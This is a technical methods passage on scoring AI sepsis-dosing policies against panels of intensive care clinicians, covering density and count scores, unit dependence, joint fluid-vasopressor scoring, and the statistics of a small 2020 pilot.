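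The choice between the definitions should depend on how the hospital will use the system. If the screen shows only the mean and the doctor sets the pump to it, the score at that point is the relevant one. The integral would suit a system that drew its doses at random, but few hospitals would want one. Mixing the two definitions is worse than using either alone, because the recorded action is a single number. If developers score that action at a point and the policy by the integral, the policy can get a different score even when it recommends exactly the dose the patient received.

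### Why the units matter

If the panel enters its fluid rates in litres, A's standard deviation of 20 mL becomes 0.02 L and the peak of the curve rises from 0.0199 to 19.9. The score for a dose of 50 mL an hour rises from 0.0078 to 7.8. Every fluid dose's score is multiplied by the same factor of 1,000, so their ranking doesn't change, but the size of a score can't be interpreted without knowing the units.

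Fluid and vasopressor scores are therefore not comparable. A normal distribution of clinicians' fluid doses with a standard deviation of 30 mL an hour has a peak density of 0.013, while one of noradrenaline doses with a standard deviation of 0.03 micrograms per kilogram per minute has a peak density of 13. If developers averaged the two drugs' scores, the fluid score would barely affect the result.

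The same problem occurs within one drug when developers average scores over cases. Suppose a clinician is sure a patient needs no noradrenaline and enters zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. Her curve peaks at 399. A policy that also recommends zero therefore gains as much from this one easy hour as from 30 hours in which it exactly matches a clinician whose standard deviation is 0.03.

Li and colleagues don't state the scale behind their published average scores, which lie between 0.29 and 0.58 across both drugs. Raw mL per hour seems implausible for the fluid scores of about 0.45, because a normal curve reaches that height only if its standard deviation is below 0.9 mL per hour. Before training, the researchers histogram-equalised the doses, stretching the scale where recorded doses were crowded and compressing it where they were rare, so that the doses spread out evenly. They may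 have scored the doses on this equalised scale too. That also seems unlikely if the scale ran from 0 to 1, because a dose picked at random would then score about 1 on average, as long as the panel's curves stayed inside the scale, and every published average would be worse than random.

Stretching the scale unevenly can also alter the ranking of doses, which a change from millilitres to litres can't. The height of a clinician's curve on the equalised scale is its ordinary height divided by how common the dose is in the records. If the records held three times as many doses near 50 mL an hour as near 150, the two would score about the same on the equalised scale, although 50 scores three times higher in ordinary units. Anyone publishing a P-score should state the units and any transformation, and fit the curves in ordinary clinical units unless there is a good reason not to.

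### Versions that do not depend on units

Several repairs remove the units, and each alters what the score measures. Here they are for the same three doses.

| Score | 50 mL/h | 100 mL/h | 150 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original density (per mL/h) | 0.0078 | 0.0049 | 0.0026 |
| Relative to the pool's highest point | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Relative to each clinician's own peak | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
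| Average tail probability | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Probability within 25 mL/h | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Dividing by the pool's highest point changes the scores least, because it preserves both the ratios between doses and A's influence. The pool for A, B and C peaks at about 54 mL an hour, so a score of 0.62 means that a dose is 62% as probable as that one. But the scores no longer reflect how much the panel agrees, because the most probable dose always scores 1, even if the clinicians are scattered across the whole range.

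Dividing each clinician's density by its peak before averaging limits her contribution at any dose to at most 1. Her contribution becomes exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from her own dose in her own standard deviations. The lead of 50 over 100 shrinks from 59% to 15%. But the least certain clinicians now have too much influence, because a clinician who enters an enormous standard deviation contributes nearly 1 at every dose. With the original density, a larger standard deviation lowers a clinician's contribution near her own dose, whereas after the division it raises her contribution at every dose except her own, where it stays at 1.

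The tail probability comes from Penn's package, which uses it to check whether new trial data conflict with experts' earlier beliefs. For a single recommended dose, it is the chance that a dose drawn from the clinician's curve would be at least as far from her stated dose as the recommendation is. It drops faster with distance than the score from the previous repair, so 150 mL an hour scores much lower. A recommendation at a given distance still scores higher when the clinician is less certain about the dose.

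The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen clinician's dose would fall within 25 mL an hour of the recommendation. This score is the easiest to explain to a doctor, and a clinician with a very narrow curve can't contribute more than 1. However, someone has to choose the width. A width of 5 mL gives 8%, 5% and 3%, nearly the same proportions as the original density, while a very large width would give every dose a high score. The width should be a difference that clinicians consider negligible, and developers should set it before they see any scores.

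A window also lets developers score a recommended dose of zero. That score should be the average of the clinicians' stated chances of giving none. If they say 70%, 20% and 0%, the score is 0.30. For any other recommendation, the score is the probability that a clinician would give a dose above zero and inside the window. Both scores are probabilities, so developers can average them over a patient's stay.

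If the policy outputs a whole distribution, it can also be scored by how much density it gives to the clinicians' doses. This addresses a fault in the integral definition, which penalises a policy for faithfully copying the panel's variety. A policy that chose doses exactly as often as this panel would, including B's and C's, would average 0.0046, while a policy that always recommended 54 would get 0.0079. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the general problem, which is that an honest forecast doesn't earn the most when a forecaster's reward is the probability she gave to what happened. Rewarding the logarithm of that probability fixes this.

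Taking the logarithm can reverse which policy scores higher. A policy centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20 has a higher integral than one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 60, 0.0061 to 0.0042. But the average log density at the clinicians' stated doses of 50, 100 and 200 is −14.3 for the narrow policy and −5.6 for the wide one, mainly because the narrow policy gives C's dose almost no density. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that the log score is invariant under smooth transformations of the scale, so the gap between the two policies would be the same in litres or on an equalised scale, because both policies are scored on the same clinicians' doses. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary P-score doesn't make the gap independent of scale, because there the doses differ and an uneven scale stretches each by a different amount. The log score is also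 minus infinity for any policy that gives a clinician's dose no probability, and it can't score a policy that outputs only a single dose.

### Scoring both drugs together

Li and colleagues' formula includes a covariance matrix, so it could score the doses of both drugs together, but they report a separate score for each drug. With separate scores, two doses can each score well even if nobody on the panel would give them together.

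Suppose that A, who gives the least fluid, relies on noradrenaline and would set it at 0.20, while B would set it at 0.12 and C at 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. We score two recommendations relative to each clinician's own peak. For the joint score, we multiply each clinician's fluid and noradrenaline values, then average the products over the panel.

| Recommendation | Fluid alone | Noradrenaline alone | Both together |
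|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mL/h with 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 50 mL/h with 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The second recommendation combines A's fluid dose with C's noradrenaline dose, so it gives little of either to a man whose mean pressure is 58. When the two doses are scored separately, it scores slightly better than A's actual plan. Its joint score is low because no single clinician's curves are high for both doses.

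Multiplying within each clinician captures the differences between clinicians' plans, but if a clinician trades one drug off against the other, we still need to ask about the dose of one drug given the dose of the other. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people running rare-disease trials, similarly advises modelling the control and treatment arms together, because experts tend to anchor one estimate on the other.

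A joint score is usually lower than either separate score because it multiplies numbers below 1, so the two kinds should never share a scale. Using the original density jointly also makes its dependence on units worse, because the score is then per mL/h and per microgram per kilogram per minute. It makes sense to report all three scores, since the separate ones show which drug causes a disagreement and the joint one shows whether the plan is reasonable as a whole.

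### A panel in two camps

Guidelines leave room for both liberal and restrictive fluid, so a panel may well split. Suppose two clinicians would give 50 mL an hour and two would give 200, all with a standard deviation of 20. Their average is 125, which none of them would choose. The P-score correctly rates 125 far lower, at 0.00002, than 50 or 200, which each score 0.0100.

Other ways of combining the panel hide the split between the two camps. The primer describes quantile aggregation, which the IDEA protocol recommends for its simplicity. It averages the experts' low, best and high values separately. Applied to this panel, it produces a single curve centred on 125 with a standard deviation of 20, so the dose nobody would give gets the highest score. The method may work well when experts are estimating the same fact, but two treatment strategies have no sensible midpoint. *Quantitative Methods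 in Finance* (2026) notes that weighted averaging can be unsatisfactory when estimates are far apart, and mentions the median as less sensitive to outliers. Here the median would also fall between the camps, and adding a fifth clinician would move it to one side.

The P-score doesn't show whether a panel is split. Suppose instead that all four clinicians have dose distributions centred on 50 mL an hour, with a standard deviation of 40. The dose of 50 again scores 0.0100, as it did in the split panel, where half the clinicians strongly favour it and half would hardly consider it. A policy developer would want to respond differently when clinicians disagree than when they agree on a dose but are rather unsure of it.

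Penn's package includes a check for this, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how far two distributions overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for identical curves. For two normal curves it is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²))

In the three-clinician example, A and B overlap by 0.59, B and C by 0.36, and A and C by only 0.05. In the panel of four, clinicians from opposite camps overlap by less than 0.001. Penn warns that when overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement that should be reported separately.

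Developers should then publish each clinician's contribution, or a score for each camp, and find out why the camps differ. Bojke and colleagues advise collecting experts' reasons along with their numbers. If the restrictive clinicians suspected a failing heart and the others didn't, the chart may have lacked information they all needed. If they read the chart the same way but practise differently, a policy that recommends 50 follows one camp's practice on an open clinical question, and a low score from the other camp doesn't indicate an error.

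## Counting the clinicians who would accept a dose

The count score, or C-score, is the share of the panel who would accept a dose. Each clinician accepts it if it falls inside her own uncertainty range and rejects it otherwise:

C(a) = [c₁(a) + c₂(a) + … + cₙ(a)] / n

where cᵢ(a) is 1 if clinician i accepts dose a and 0 if she rejects it. Every vote is worth the same, so a very confident clinician can't dominate this score as A did the density score. With three clinicians, the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

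### Doses that nobody would accept

A policy's average count score can be high even if it sometimes recommends doses that every clinician would refuse. Suppose two of three clinicians accept every dose policy X recommends. All three accept policy Y's dose in four hours out of five, and none accept it in the fifth. Y has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.67, but over a 48-hour stay it would recommend about ten doses that no clinician accepts, while X would recommend none.

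Li and colleagues also report the zero count, the share of scored decisions in which no panel member's range includes the dose. The zero count bears more directly on safety than an average does, because one badly wrong infusion can injure a patient even if the doses in all the other hours are sensible. Developers can also investigate the specific hours it counts.

The policy won't be at fault in every hour when no clinician on the panel accepts its dose. The recorded dose can also fall outside every clinician's range. Li and colleagues suggest that this may happen when the monitoring data don't reflect something that happened to the patient, such as another intervention. In such an hour, the panel is also judging the policy's dose from an incomplete chart. The hours to look at first are those in which some of the panel accept the recorded dose and nobody accepts the policy's.

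Zero counts from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. If each clinician independently had a 30% chance of accepting a dose, a panel of three would reject it unanimously 34% of the time and a panel of ten only 3% of the time.

### The published threshold

Li and colleagues define the C-score in their text as the proportion of clinicians who "could have chosen that action with 99% confidence", but their formula uses a different rule. It counts a clinician as accepting a dose if the height of her density curve at that dose is at least 0.01. This threshold may come from treating 0.01 as the 1% left over from 99%, but the height of a density curve isn't a probability, and it changes with the dose units.

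The three clinicians from the previous example would give the 70 kg man 50, 100 and 200 mL of fluid an hour, with standard deviations of 20, 30 and 40. Here are their count scores under the formula.

| Units for the formula | 50 mL/h | 100 mL/h | 150 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| mL per hour | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Litres per hour | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

In millilitres, A accepts only the first of these doses, B accepts only the second, and C accepts none. C would even reject the 200 mL an hour she proposed herself, because her curve peaks at 0.00997, just under the threshold. Switching to litres multiplies the height of every curve by 1,000, so C accepts both 100 and 150 mL an hour, even though the clinicians' opinions are the same.

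C handles wide curves poorly because they are also low. A normal curve peaks at 1/(σ√(2π)), which drops below 0.01 once the standard deviation exceeds about 39.9 units. C then counts the clinician as rejecting every dose. For smaller standard deviations, each clinician's accepted range extends σ√(2 ln(39.9/σ)) either side of her own dose. The table compares this range with the central 99% of her curve.

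| Standard deviation (mL/h) | Range under the formula (mL/h) | Central 99% (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 10 | ± 13 |
| 10 | ± 17 | ± 26 |
| 24 | ± 24 | ± 62 |
| 30 | ± 23 | ± 77 |
| 39 | ± 8 | ± 100 |
| 40 | none | ± 103 |

Under the formula, the range of doses a clinician would accept widens until the standard deviation reaches about 24 and then narrows, so the most uncertain clinicians become the strictest.

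For noradrenaline in its usual units, the same threshold is far too low. At the 99% level, the doctor who entered 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03 should reject the policy's 0.20. But her density at 0.20 is still 0.05, five times the threshold, so the formula counts her as accepting it. It also counts her as accepting a dose of zero. A developer who applied the formula in ordinary clinical units would conclude that clinicians are strict about fluid and lenient about vasopressors, even though the formula produced both results.

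The error may have done little harm in the 2020 pilot. The formula matches the 99% rule exactly for a clinician whose standard deviation is 1.45 units. Whatever scale the team used, the size of their density scores suggests that many of the standard deviations were below 0.9 units. For standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.9, the formula's range covers 99.4% to 99.8% of the curve, slightly more than the intended 99%. The team may also have programmed the 99% rule correctly and made the error only when writing down the formula. The printed formula could be much less accurate if someone reuses it on another scale.

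### A rule that matches 99%

A density threshold is reasonable if it is set separately for each clinician. O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, explains that the smallest region containing a given share of a distribution, called the highest density region, usually consists of all the points where the density exceeds some cut-off. The cut-off must be calculated from the chosen share. For 99% of a normal curve, it is 0.0145 divided by the standard deviation, or 0.00072 for A, 0.00048 for B and 0.00036 for C, per mL/h. Switching to litres multiplies both the densities and the cut-offs by 1,000, so no clinician's vote changes.

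For a normal curve there is no need to calculate densities at all. The clinician accepts a dose if it is within 2.576 of her standard deviations of her own dose:

cᵢ(a) = 1 if |a − μᵢ| ≤ 2.576 σᵢ, and 0 otherwise

This gives A a range of 0 to 102 mL an hour, once we cut off the impossible negative doses. B's range is 23 to 177, and C's is 97 to 303, which means C accepts her own dose again. The scores for doses of 50, 100 and 150 are 2/3, 1 and 2/3.

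The formula in litres happened to give the same three scores. Its ranges extend between 3.7 and 3.9 standard deviations for these clinicians. At 125 mL an hour, all three clinicians accept the dose under that formula, but A rejects it under the 99% rule.

The general version is still useful for a clinician whose curve has two peaks. *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation* (Samworth and Wand, 2010) defines the region purely by the height of the curve, so it can consist of separate pieces. If a doctor would give either no fluid or 500 mL, depending on an ultrasound she hasn't yet seen, the region can include doses near both and leave out 250 mL.

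### Judging both drugs together

To count votes on a whole plan, developers need one number for how far it is from the clinician's own plan in both drugs. The Mahalanobis distance provides it. For one drug, the distance is simply the number of standard deviations between the two doses. For two drugs that a clinician sets independently, we square that number for each drug and add:

D² = (fluid difference / fluid standard deviation)² + (noradrenaline difference / noradrenaline standard deviation)²

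The units cancel, so millilitres and litres give the same answer. If the clinician's two doses are linked, the general form is

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where a is the recommended pair of doses, μ is the clinician's own pair, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the two variances and the strength of the link.

The cut-off has to grow with the number of drugs, because each extra drug adds a squared difference to D². When the doses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each drug. The 99% cut-offs in the table *Critical values for χ²-distribution* are 6.63 for one drug, which is 2.576 squared, and 9.21 for two.

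The degrees of freedom are easy to get wrong. In *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, Etherington (2019) traces the use of one degree of freedom too few through the ecology literature and into a popular software package. With two drugs, that mistake would lower the cut-off from 9.21 to 6.63, and the supposed 99% region would hold only 96.4% of the clinician's distribution.

Suppose again that A, B and C would give noradrenaline at 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. The table shows D² for two plans the policy might recommend.

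| Clinician's own plan | 50 mL/h with 0.20 | 50 mL/h with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A (50 mL/h with 0.20) | 0 | 14.1 |
| B (100 mL/h with 0.12) | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| C (200 mL/h with 0.05) | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| Share with D² of 9.21 or less | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every dose in these plans gets 2/3 when each drug is scored separately, but the plan that gives little of either drug loses a vote when the drugs are scored together. The mistake that Etherington describes would also matter here, because B would wrongly reject the first plan at a cut-off of 6.63.

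The calculation so far treats each clinician's two doses as independent. If each clinician tends to give less of one drug when giving more of the other, with a correlation of −0.6, B's D² falls to 4.3 for the first plan and rises to 14.6 for the second. The first plan's count score stays at 2/3, but the second's drops to zero. Developers who didn't ask about the correlation would miss this.

The joint rule rejects some plans that two separate rules would accept and accepts some that they would reject. A plan that is 2.5 standard deviations from the clinician's in each drug passes both separate tests but fails the joint one, with a D² of 12.5. A plan that is 2.8 away in one drug and matches the clinician's in the other fails a separate test but passes the joint one, with a D² of 7.8. *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores* studies the same contrast in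 psychological tests and proves that if the distance limit stays fixed while the number of variables grows, the joint region eventually holds a negligible fraction of the probability inside the separate limits. A cut-off chosen for one drug should therefore never be used for a plan with several.

### Preferred doses and acceptable doses

The two scores rank the fluid doses differently. A dose of 50 mL an hour has the higher density score, 0.0078 against 0.0049 for 100, but 100 has the higher count score, 1 against 2/3. A clinician from this panel would be more likely to give 50, but fewer of the panel would object to 100.

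Li and colleagues favour the count as a measure of what is clinically acceptable because it "allows for a certain level of disagreement" and so leaves the policy some room to explore. In the example, A and B accept every dose between 23 and 97 mL an hour and C accepts none of them, so the count stays at 2/3. Within that range, the density score more than doubles, from 0.0032 at 25 mL an hour to 0.0079 at 54. If a policy learns to give less fluid than most doctors do, its density score falls as its doses move further from the ones they prefer, but its count score doesn't fall until a dose crosses a clinician's limit. Past that limit, the count score falls whether the lower dose is an improvement or a mistake.

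The count also detects some split panels that the density score can't. A dose of 50 had the same density score on the panel split between 50 and 200 as on the panel that agreed on 50, but its count is 1/2 on the split panel and 1 on the other. The midpoint dose of 125 has a count of zero on the split panel.

### How much depends on the level

Nothing about patient care makes 99% the right level. These are the results at three levels, using the corrected rule.

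| Level | A's range (mL/h) | B's range (mL/h) | C's range (mL/h) | Score for 50 | Score for 100 | Score for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24–76 | 62–138 | 149–251 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 95% | 11–89 | 41–159 | 122–278 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 99% | 0–102 | 23–177 | 97–303 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

A dose of 100 has the lowest score at the 95% level and the highest at the 99% level. It lies exactly 2.5 standard deviations from both A's dose and C's, so both change from rejecting it to accepting it when the level reaches 98.8%. Only doses between 97 and 102 get a perfect score at 99%. According to A's curve, she would give 100 or more about six times in a thousand, so counting that dose as acceptable to her is lenient.

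Zero counts are just as sensitive to the choice of level. None of the three clinicians accepts a dose of 145 mL an hour at the 80% level, because it falls between B's range and C's, but two accept it at the 95% level.

The same problem arises in medical statistics, where the guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that results can vary with the cut-point and distinguishes cut-points fixed in advance from those picked after several analyses of the data. Developers should choose the level before anyone scores the policy, and publish the scores at the other two levels as well. If the policy beats its rival at only one of the three levels, the result depends on the choice of level as well as on the policy.

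### What a vote leaves out

A clinician who gives vague answers will accept almost any dose. Suppose a fourth clinician joins the panel and would give 100 mL an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. Her 99% range runs from 0 to 357 mL an hour. If she answers like this for every patient, the policy's zero count for fluid will be close to zero even if it doses badly, because a dose accepted by one clinician is left out of the count. Developers can detect this by recalculating the zero count with each clinician left out in turn. If the count rises sharply without one clinician, that clinician's wide ranges were keeping doses that everyone else rejected out of the count.

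A yes/no vote also hides near misses. C rejects 96 mL an hour and accepts 98, but her vote on 96 is the same as her vote on no fluid. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes the general problem: different values count as equal when they fall on the same side of an arbitrary line. Publishing how far each rejected dose was from the nearest clinician's limit helps. Etherington recommends converting each D² into a probability between 0 and 1, which for one drug is the tail probability from the previous section.

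A graded score based on plain dose differences has other problems. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares a policy with the recorded doses of several drugs. For each drug, the researchers divide the absolute difference between the two doses by the largest recorded dose of that drug. They average the results over drugs and time, then subtract the average from 1. A near miss lowers the score only slightly, as it should. But if the largest recorded noradrenaline rate were 1.0 and the doctor gave 0.10, recommending 0.20 would score 0.90 for that hour. Recommending none would also score 0.90, even though it would leave the 70 kg man without the drug that is holding up his blood pressure.

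The count score also doesn't distinguish overdose from underdose. Fluid doses of 50 and 150 mL an hour both score 2/3 at the 99% level, but C rejects 50 as too low and A rejects 150 as too high. If the man's heart is failing, A's objection is probably more serious. Three fractions would show the difference: the share of the panel who accept the dose, the share who find it too low and the share who find it too high. These are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for 50 mL an hour, and 2/3, 0 and 1/3 for 150. Zero counts need the same breakdown, because a dose above every clinician's range and a dose below every range need different corrections.

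Small differences in the same direction can also add up over a stay. C would give 200 mL in an hour but would accept as little as 97 mL. If the policy recommended 97 mL every hour for a day, she would accept each dose, but the patient would receive about 2.5 litres less than she intended. If her own choices varied independently from hour to hour, the standard deviation of her 24-hour total would be only about 200 mL, so she would practically never give so little over a day. Developers should therefore ask clinicians about the running total as well as the hourly rate.

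### Asking for the limits directly

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the lowest and highest doses each clinician says she would accept, rather than a range fitted to her mean and standard deviation.

Suppose A is worried about the man's lungs and would accept 0 to 75 mL an hour. B would accept 50 to 250, and C, who thinks he is still short of fluid, would accept 150 to 400. The scores for 50, 100 and 150 become 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The dose of 100 now has the lowest score, though it had a perfect score at 99%. The fitted ranges for A and C had both included it, but it is more than A would accept and less than C would.

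Direct limits still produce a yes/no vote, which doesn't show near misses unless developers also report how far the dose falls outside each clinician's limits. Developers could also ask for a second, wider pair of limits, beyond which the clinician would intervene to stop the infusion. A count of zero under the wider limits would mean that everyone on the panel would stop the dose, which is a much more serious finding than a count of zero under the original limits.

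Another approach is to have experts rate each treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave five experienced intensive care doctors six difficult sepsis cases with 14 to 16 treatment options each. The doctors rated every option from 1, most likely to harm the patient, to 7, most likely to help, without seeing any AI output. Ratings work well for capturing the direction of an error, because an expert can rate slightly too much fluid as harmful and slightly too little as harmless. They also separate the best treatments from reasonable ones. In each case, one to four options got the top score, and at least three were rated as somewhat likely to help.

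The researchers then compared how often 228 other doctors chose a top-rated option under different forms of AI advice. The comparison hardly changed when they also counted options rated 6 or above, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. Without advice, doctors chose a top-rated option in only 47.1% of 225 decisions, so even experienced doctors' choices are a poor guide to what an expert panel will rate most highly.

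The options were too broad for checking exact doses. Over four hours, a doctor could choose up to a litre of fluid or more than a litre, and one vasopressor or several, so noradrenaline at 0.10 and at 0.20 would be the same option. The experts' ratings differed by more than three points on 28 of the 88 options, and Sivaraman and colleagues had them discuss each of these and agree on a single score. On a seven-point scale, a gap that large means at least one expert thought the treatment would probably harm the patient and another thought it would probably help. A developer who wants to count acceptances should keep the ratings from before the discussion, because the agreed score doesn't show how many experts would have refused.

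## Reading the scores: the 2020 pilot, human baselines and sample size

The only published P-scores and C-scores appear to come from a pilot that Li and colleagues ran to test their method. Three intensive care consultants from one London hospital trust reviewed 10 patient trajectories from MIMIC-III. The researchers used the consultants' answers to score the recorded doses, the 2018 AI Clinician's doses and those from their own new policy.

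| Score | Recorded action | AI Clinician | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: density score | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluid: count score | 0.578 (52/90) | 0.622 (56/90) | 0.644 (58/90) |
| Fluid: zero count | 0.133 (4/30) | 0.100 (3/30) | 0.033 (1/30) |
| Vasopressor: density score | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressor: count score | 0.700 (63/90) | 0.467 (42/90) | 0.644 (58/90) |
| Vasopressor: zero count | 0.033 (1/30) | 0.233 (7/30) | 0.033 (1/30) |

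The paper gives only decimals, so the fractions in brackets are inferred. Every zero count is a whole number of thirtieths and every count score is a whole number of ninetieths, which fits 30 decisions, each judged by three consultants. Sixty decisions would also fit, but only if all twelve numerators happened to be even. Thirty decisions on 10 patients suggests three per patient. The calculations below rely on these numbers.

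### The vasopressor result

The clearest difference in the table is on vasopressors. In seven of the 30 decisions, no consultant accepted the AI Clinician's dose, compared with one decision each for the recorded action and the new policy. The AI Clinician's density score is about half the recorded action's. Some of the disagreement may come from its design, since it picks one of five dose levels every four hours, while the consultants were setting an exact dose for one hour. The table doesn't show whether the rejected doses were too high or too low.

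Even this difference is less certain than it looks. Comparing the AI Clinician with the new policy depends on the decisions in which the consultants unanimously rejected one policy's dose but not the other's. If the new policy's single failure was on one of the seven decisions where the AI Clinician also failed, the split is 6 to 0. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it was on a different decision, the split is 7 to 1 and the probability is about 7%. Li and colleagues don't report which it was. Both calculations assume the decisions are independent, but each patient contributed three decisions, so the AI Clinician's seven failures could have come from only three patients.

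### Why the recorded doses failed too

The recorded action is a control, because a doctor at the bedside gave that dose. It still fell outside all three consultants' ranges in 13.3% of fluid decisions.

Li and colleagues suggest that the data may have missed an event. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a core problem of the field is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. If a patient started to bleed and the doctor gave a litre of fluid, the chart might show the bleed only as a slightly lower blood pressure. The data may also have been out of date, because the researchers filled gaps in the measurements by carrying the last value forward.

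Other explanations fit the same result:

- **Different practice.** The patients were treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and the consultants were working in London years later.
- **Narrow ranges.** Experts tend to be overconfident, so a reasonable dose can fall outside all three ranges.
- **Non-clinical reasons.** *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these also influence treatment decisions. A busy nurse might change a bag of fluid an hour late, for example.
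- **Data processing.** The researchers adjusted fluid volumes for tonicity, roughly how concentrated each fluid is, so the recorded dose may differ from the volume that the patient received.
- **A poor decision.** The bedside doctor may simply have given the wrong amount.

Developers can narrow these down by showing the consultants the recorded dose once their answers are final, and asking what would have to be true of the patient for that dose to make sense. Someone can then look for this in the clinical notes.

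### Why a higher fluid score does not mean safer care

The new policy beat the recorded action on the fluid count score, with 58 acceptances to 52, only because the consultants unanimously rejected three fewer of its decisions. If we leave out the unanimous rejections, both have an acceptance rate of two-thirds (58 of 87 for the new policy and 52 of 78 for the recorded action).

The panel may have known too little in those decisions. In the bleeding patient's case, three consultants who couldn't see the bleeding might all reject the litre and accept a policy's 100 mL. The policy would gain three votes for a dose that could have killed the patient. The policy and the panel work from similar data, so they can easily agree and both be wrong.

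A policy can also score higher than individual clinicians by recommending an average dose. Suppose clinicians' fluid doses for one patient are normally distributed with a mean of 150 mL an hour and a standard deviation of 50, and each clinician accepts any dose within 75 mL of her own. If the policy recommends 150, 87% of them would accept it. On average, only 71% would accept the dose of a randomly chosen colleague, because her dose and theirs both vary. Li and colleagues trained their policy partly to imitate clinicians, which would push it towards the average. That dose may be sensible, but its higher score isn't evidence that patients do better on it.

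### How precise the pilot is

One unanimous rejection in 30 decisions has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 17%. With hourly dosing over a 48-hour stay, that would range from one such dose in about 25 stays to about eight per stay. The interval is 4% to 31% for the four rejections of the recorded fluid action and 10% to 42% for the seven rejections of the AI Clinician's vasopressor action.

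The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable here because it gives −3% to 10% for 1 in 30 and an interval of zero width for 0 in 30. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known success rates and found that such intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is 0.6% to 17% for 1 in 30. The exact interval is slightly too cautious, which is acceptable in a safety check.

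All of these intervals assume that decisions are independent, but three decisions about one patient share the same illness and the same gaps in the chart. If a policy chooses a poor dose for a patient with a failing heart at noon, it will probably do so again at one o'clock. Judgements by the same consultant are also linked, because a consultant who enters wide ranges will accept more doses for every patient.

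Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula for the variance of an average over two crossed groups, such as patients and clinicians. For the pilot's 90 judgements it becomes

variance = σ²(patients) / 10 + σ²(clinicians) / 3 + σ²(remainder) / 90

where each σ² measures how much acceptance varies for that reason. Suppose acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 between patients and 0.10 between clinicians. The new policy's count score of 0.64 then has a 95% margin of about ±0.17, while treating the judgements as independent would give ±0.10. With 100 patients instead of 10, the margin would still be ±0.12. With three clinicians it could never fall below ±0.11, however many patients they reviewed.

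### Resampling patients and clinicians

In practice, nobody knows these variances in advance. Developers can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random redraws of the data. Redrawing single judgements ignores the links between them, and Owen calls the result "seriously misleading". His pigeonhole bootstrap redraws patients and clinicians separately. For the pilot, it would work like this:

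1. Draw 10 patients at random from the 10, allowing repeats, and keep all of each patient's decisions together.
2. Draw three clinicians from the three in the same way.
3. Keep every judgement by a drawn clinician on a drawn patient. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, the repeats multiply, so if a patient comes up twice and a clinician three times, each of their shared judgements counts six times.
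4. Subtract the recorded action's count score from the policy's, using the same judgements for both.
5. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, but Owen shows that this one slightly overstates the variance in large tables. It can't make up for having only three clinicians on the panel. One draw in nine will consist of the same clinician three times, and three people are too few to show how much clinicians in general differ.

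For zero counts, where every clinician rejects the dose, developers should keep the panel fixed and redraw only patients. The result then applies only to that panel. Redrawing clinicians would make unanimous rejections more common, because a draw that repeats a clinician has fewer distinct people who could accept a dose. Even with a fixed panel, the bootstrap is unreliable for rare events. The new policy had 1 unanimous rejection in 30, for which the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 10%. With none, every redraw would have given zero.

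It is safer to count patients than decisions. One of the 10 patients had a decision in which no consultant accepted the new policy's fluid dose, and the exact interval for 1 in 10 is 0.3% to 45%. This is the share of patients with at least one such decision among the three scored, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate per decision.

### The human baseline

A count score of 0.644 should be compared with the human baseline rather than with 1.0, because clinicians would not accept all of one another's doses either. The human baseline is the score that clinicians' own doses get when the rest of the panel judges them. Li and colleagues write that the recorded action's density score should be similar to the score of the doses their participants proposed, but they don't report the participants' score.

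To calculate the baseline, developers leave out one clinician at a time and score her dose against the others' ranges. This table uses the corrected 99% rule to do so for the three clinicians from the earlier examples, who would give 50, 100 and 200 mL of fluid an hour.

| Dose | Clinicians judging it | Count score |
|---|---|---|
| A's 50 mL/h | B and C | 1/2 |
| B's 100 mL/h | A and C | 1 |
| C's 200 mL/h | A and B | 0 |
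| Average of the clinicians' doses | | 1/2 |
| Policy's 30 mL/h | Each of the three pairs | 2/3 |

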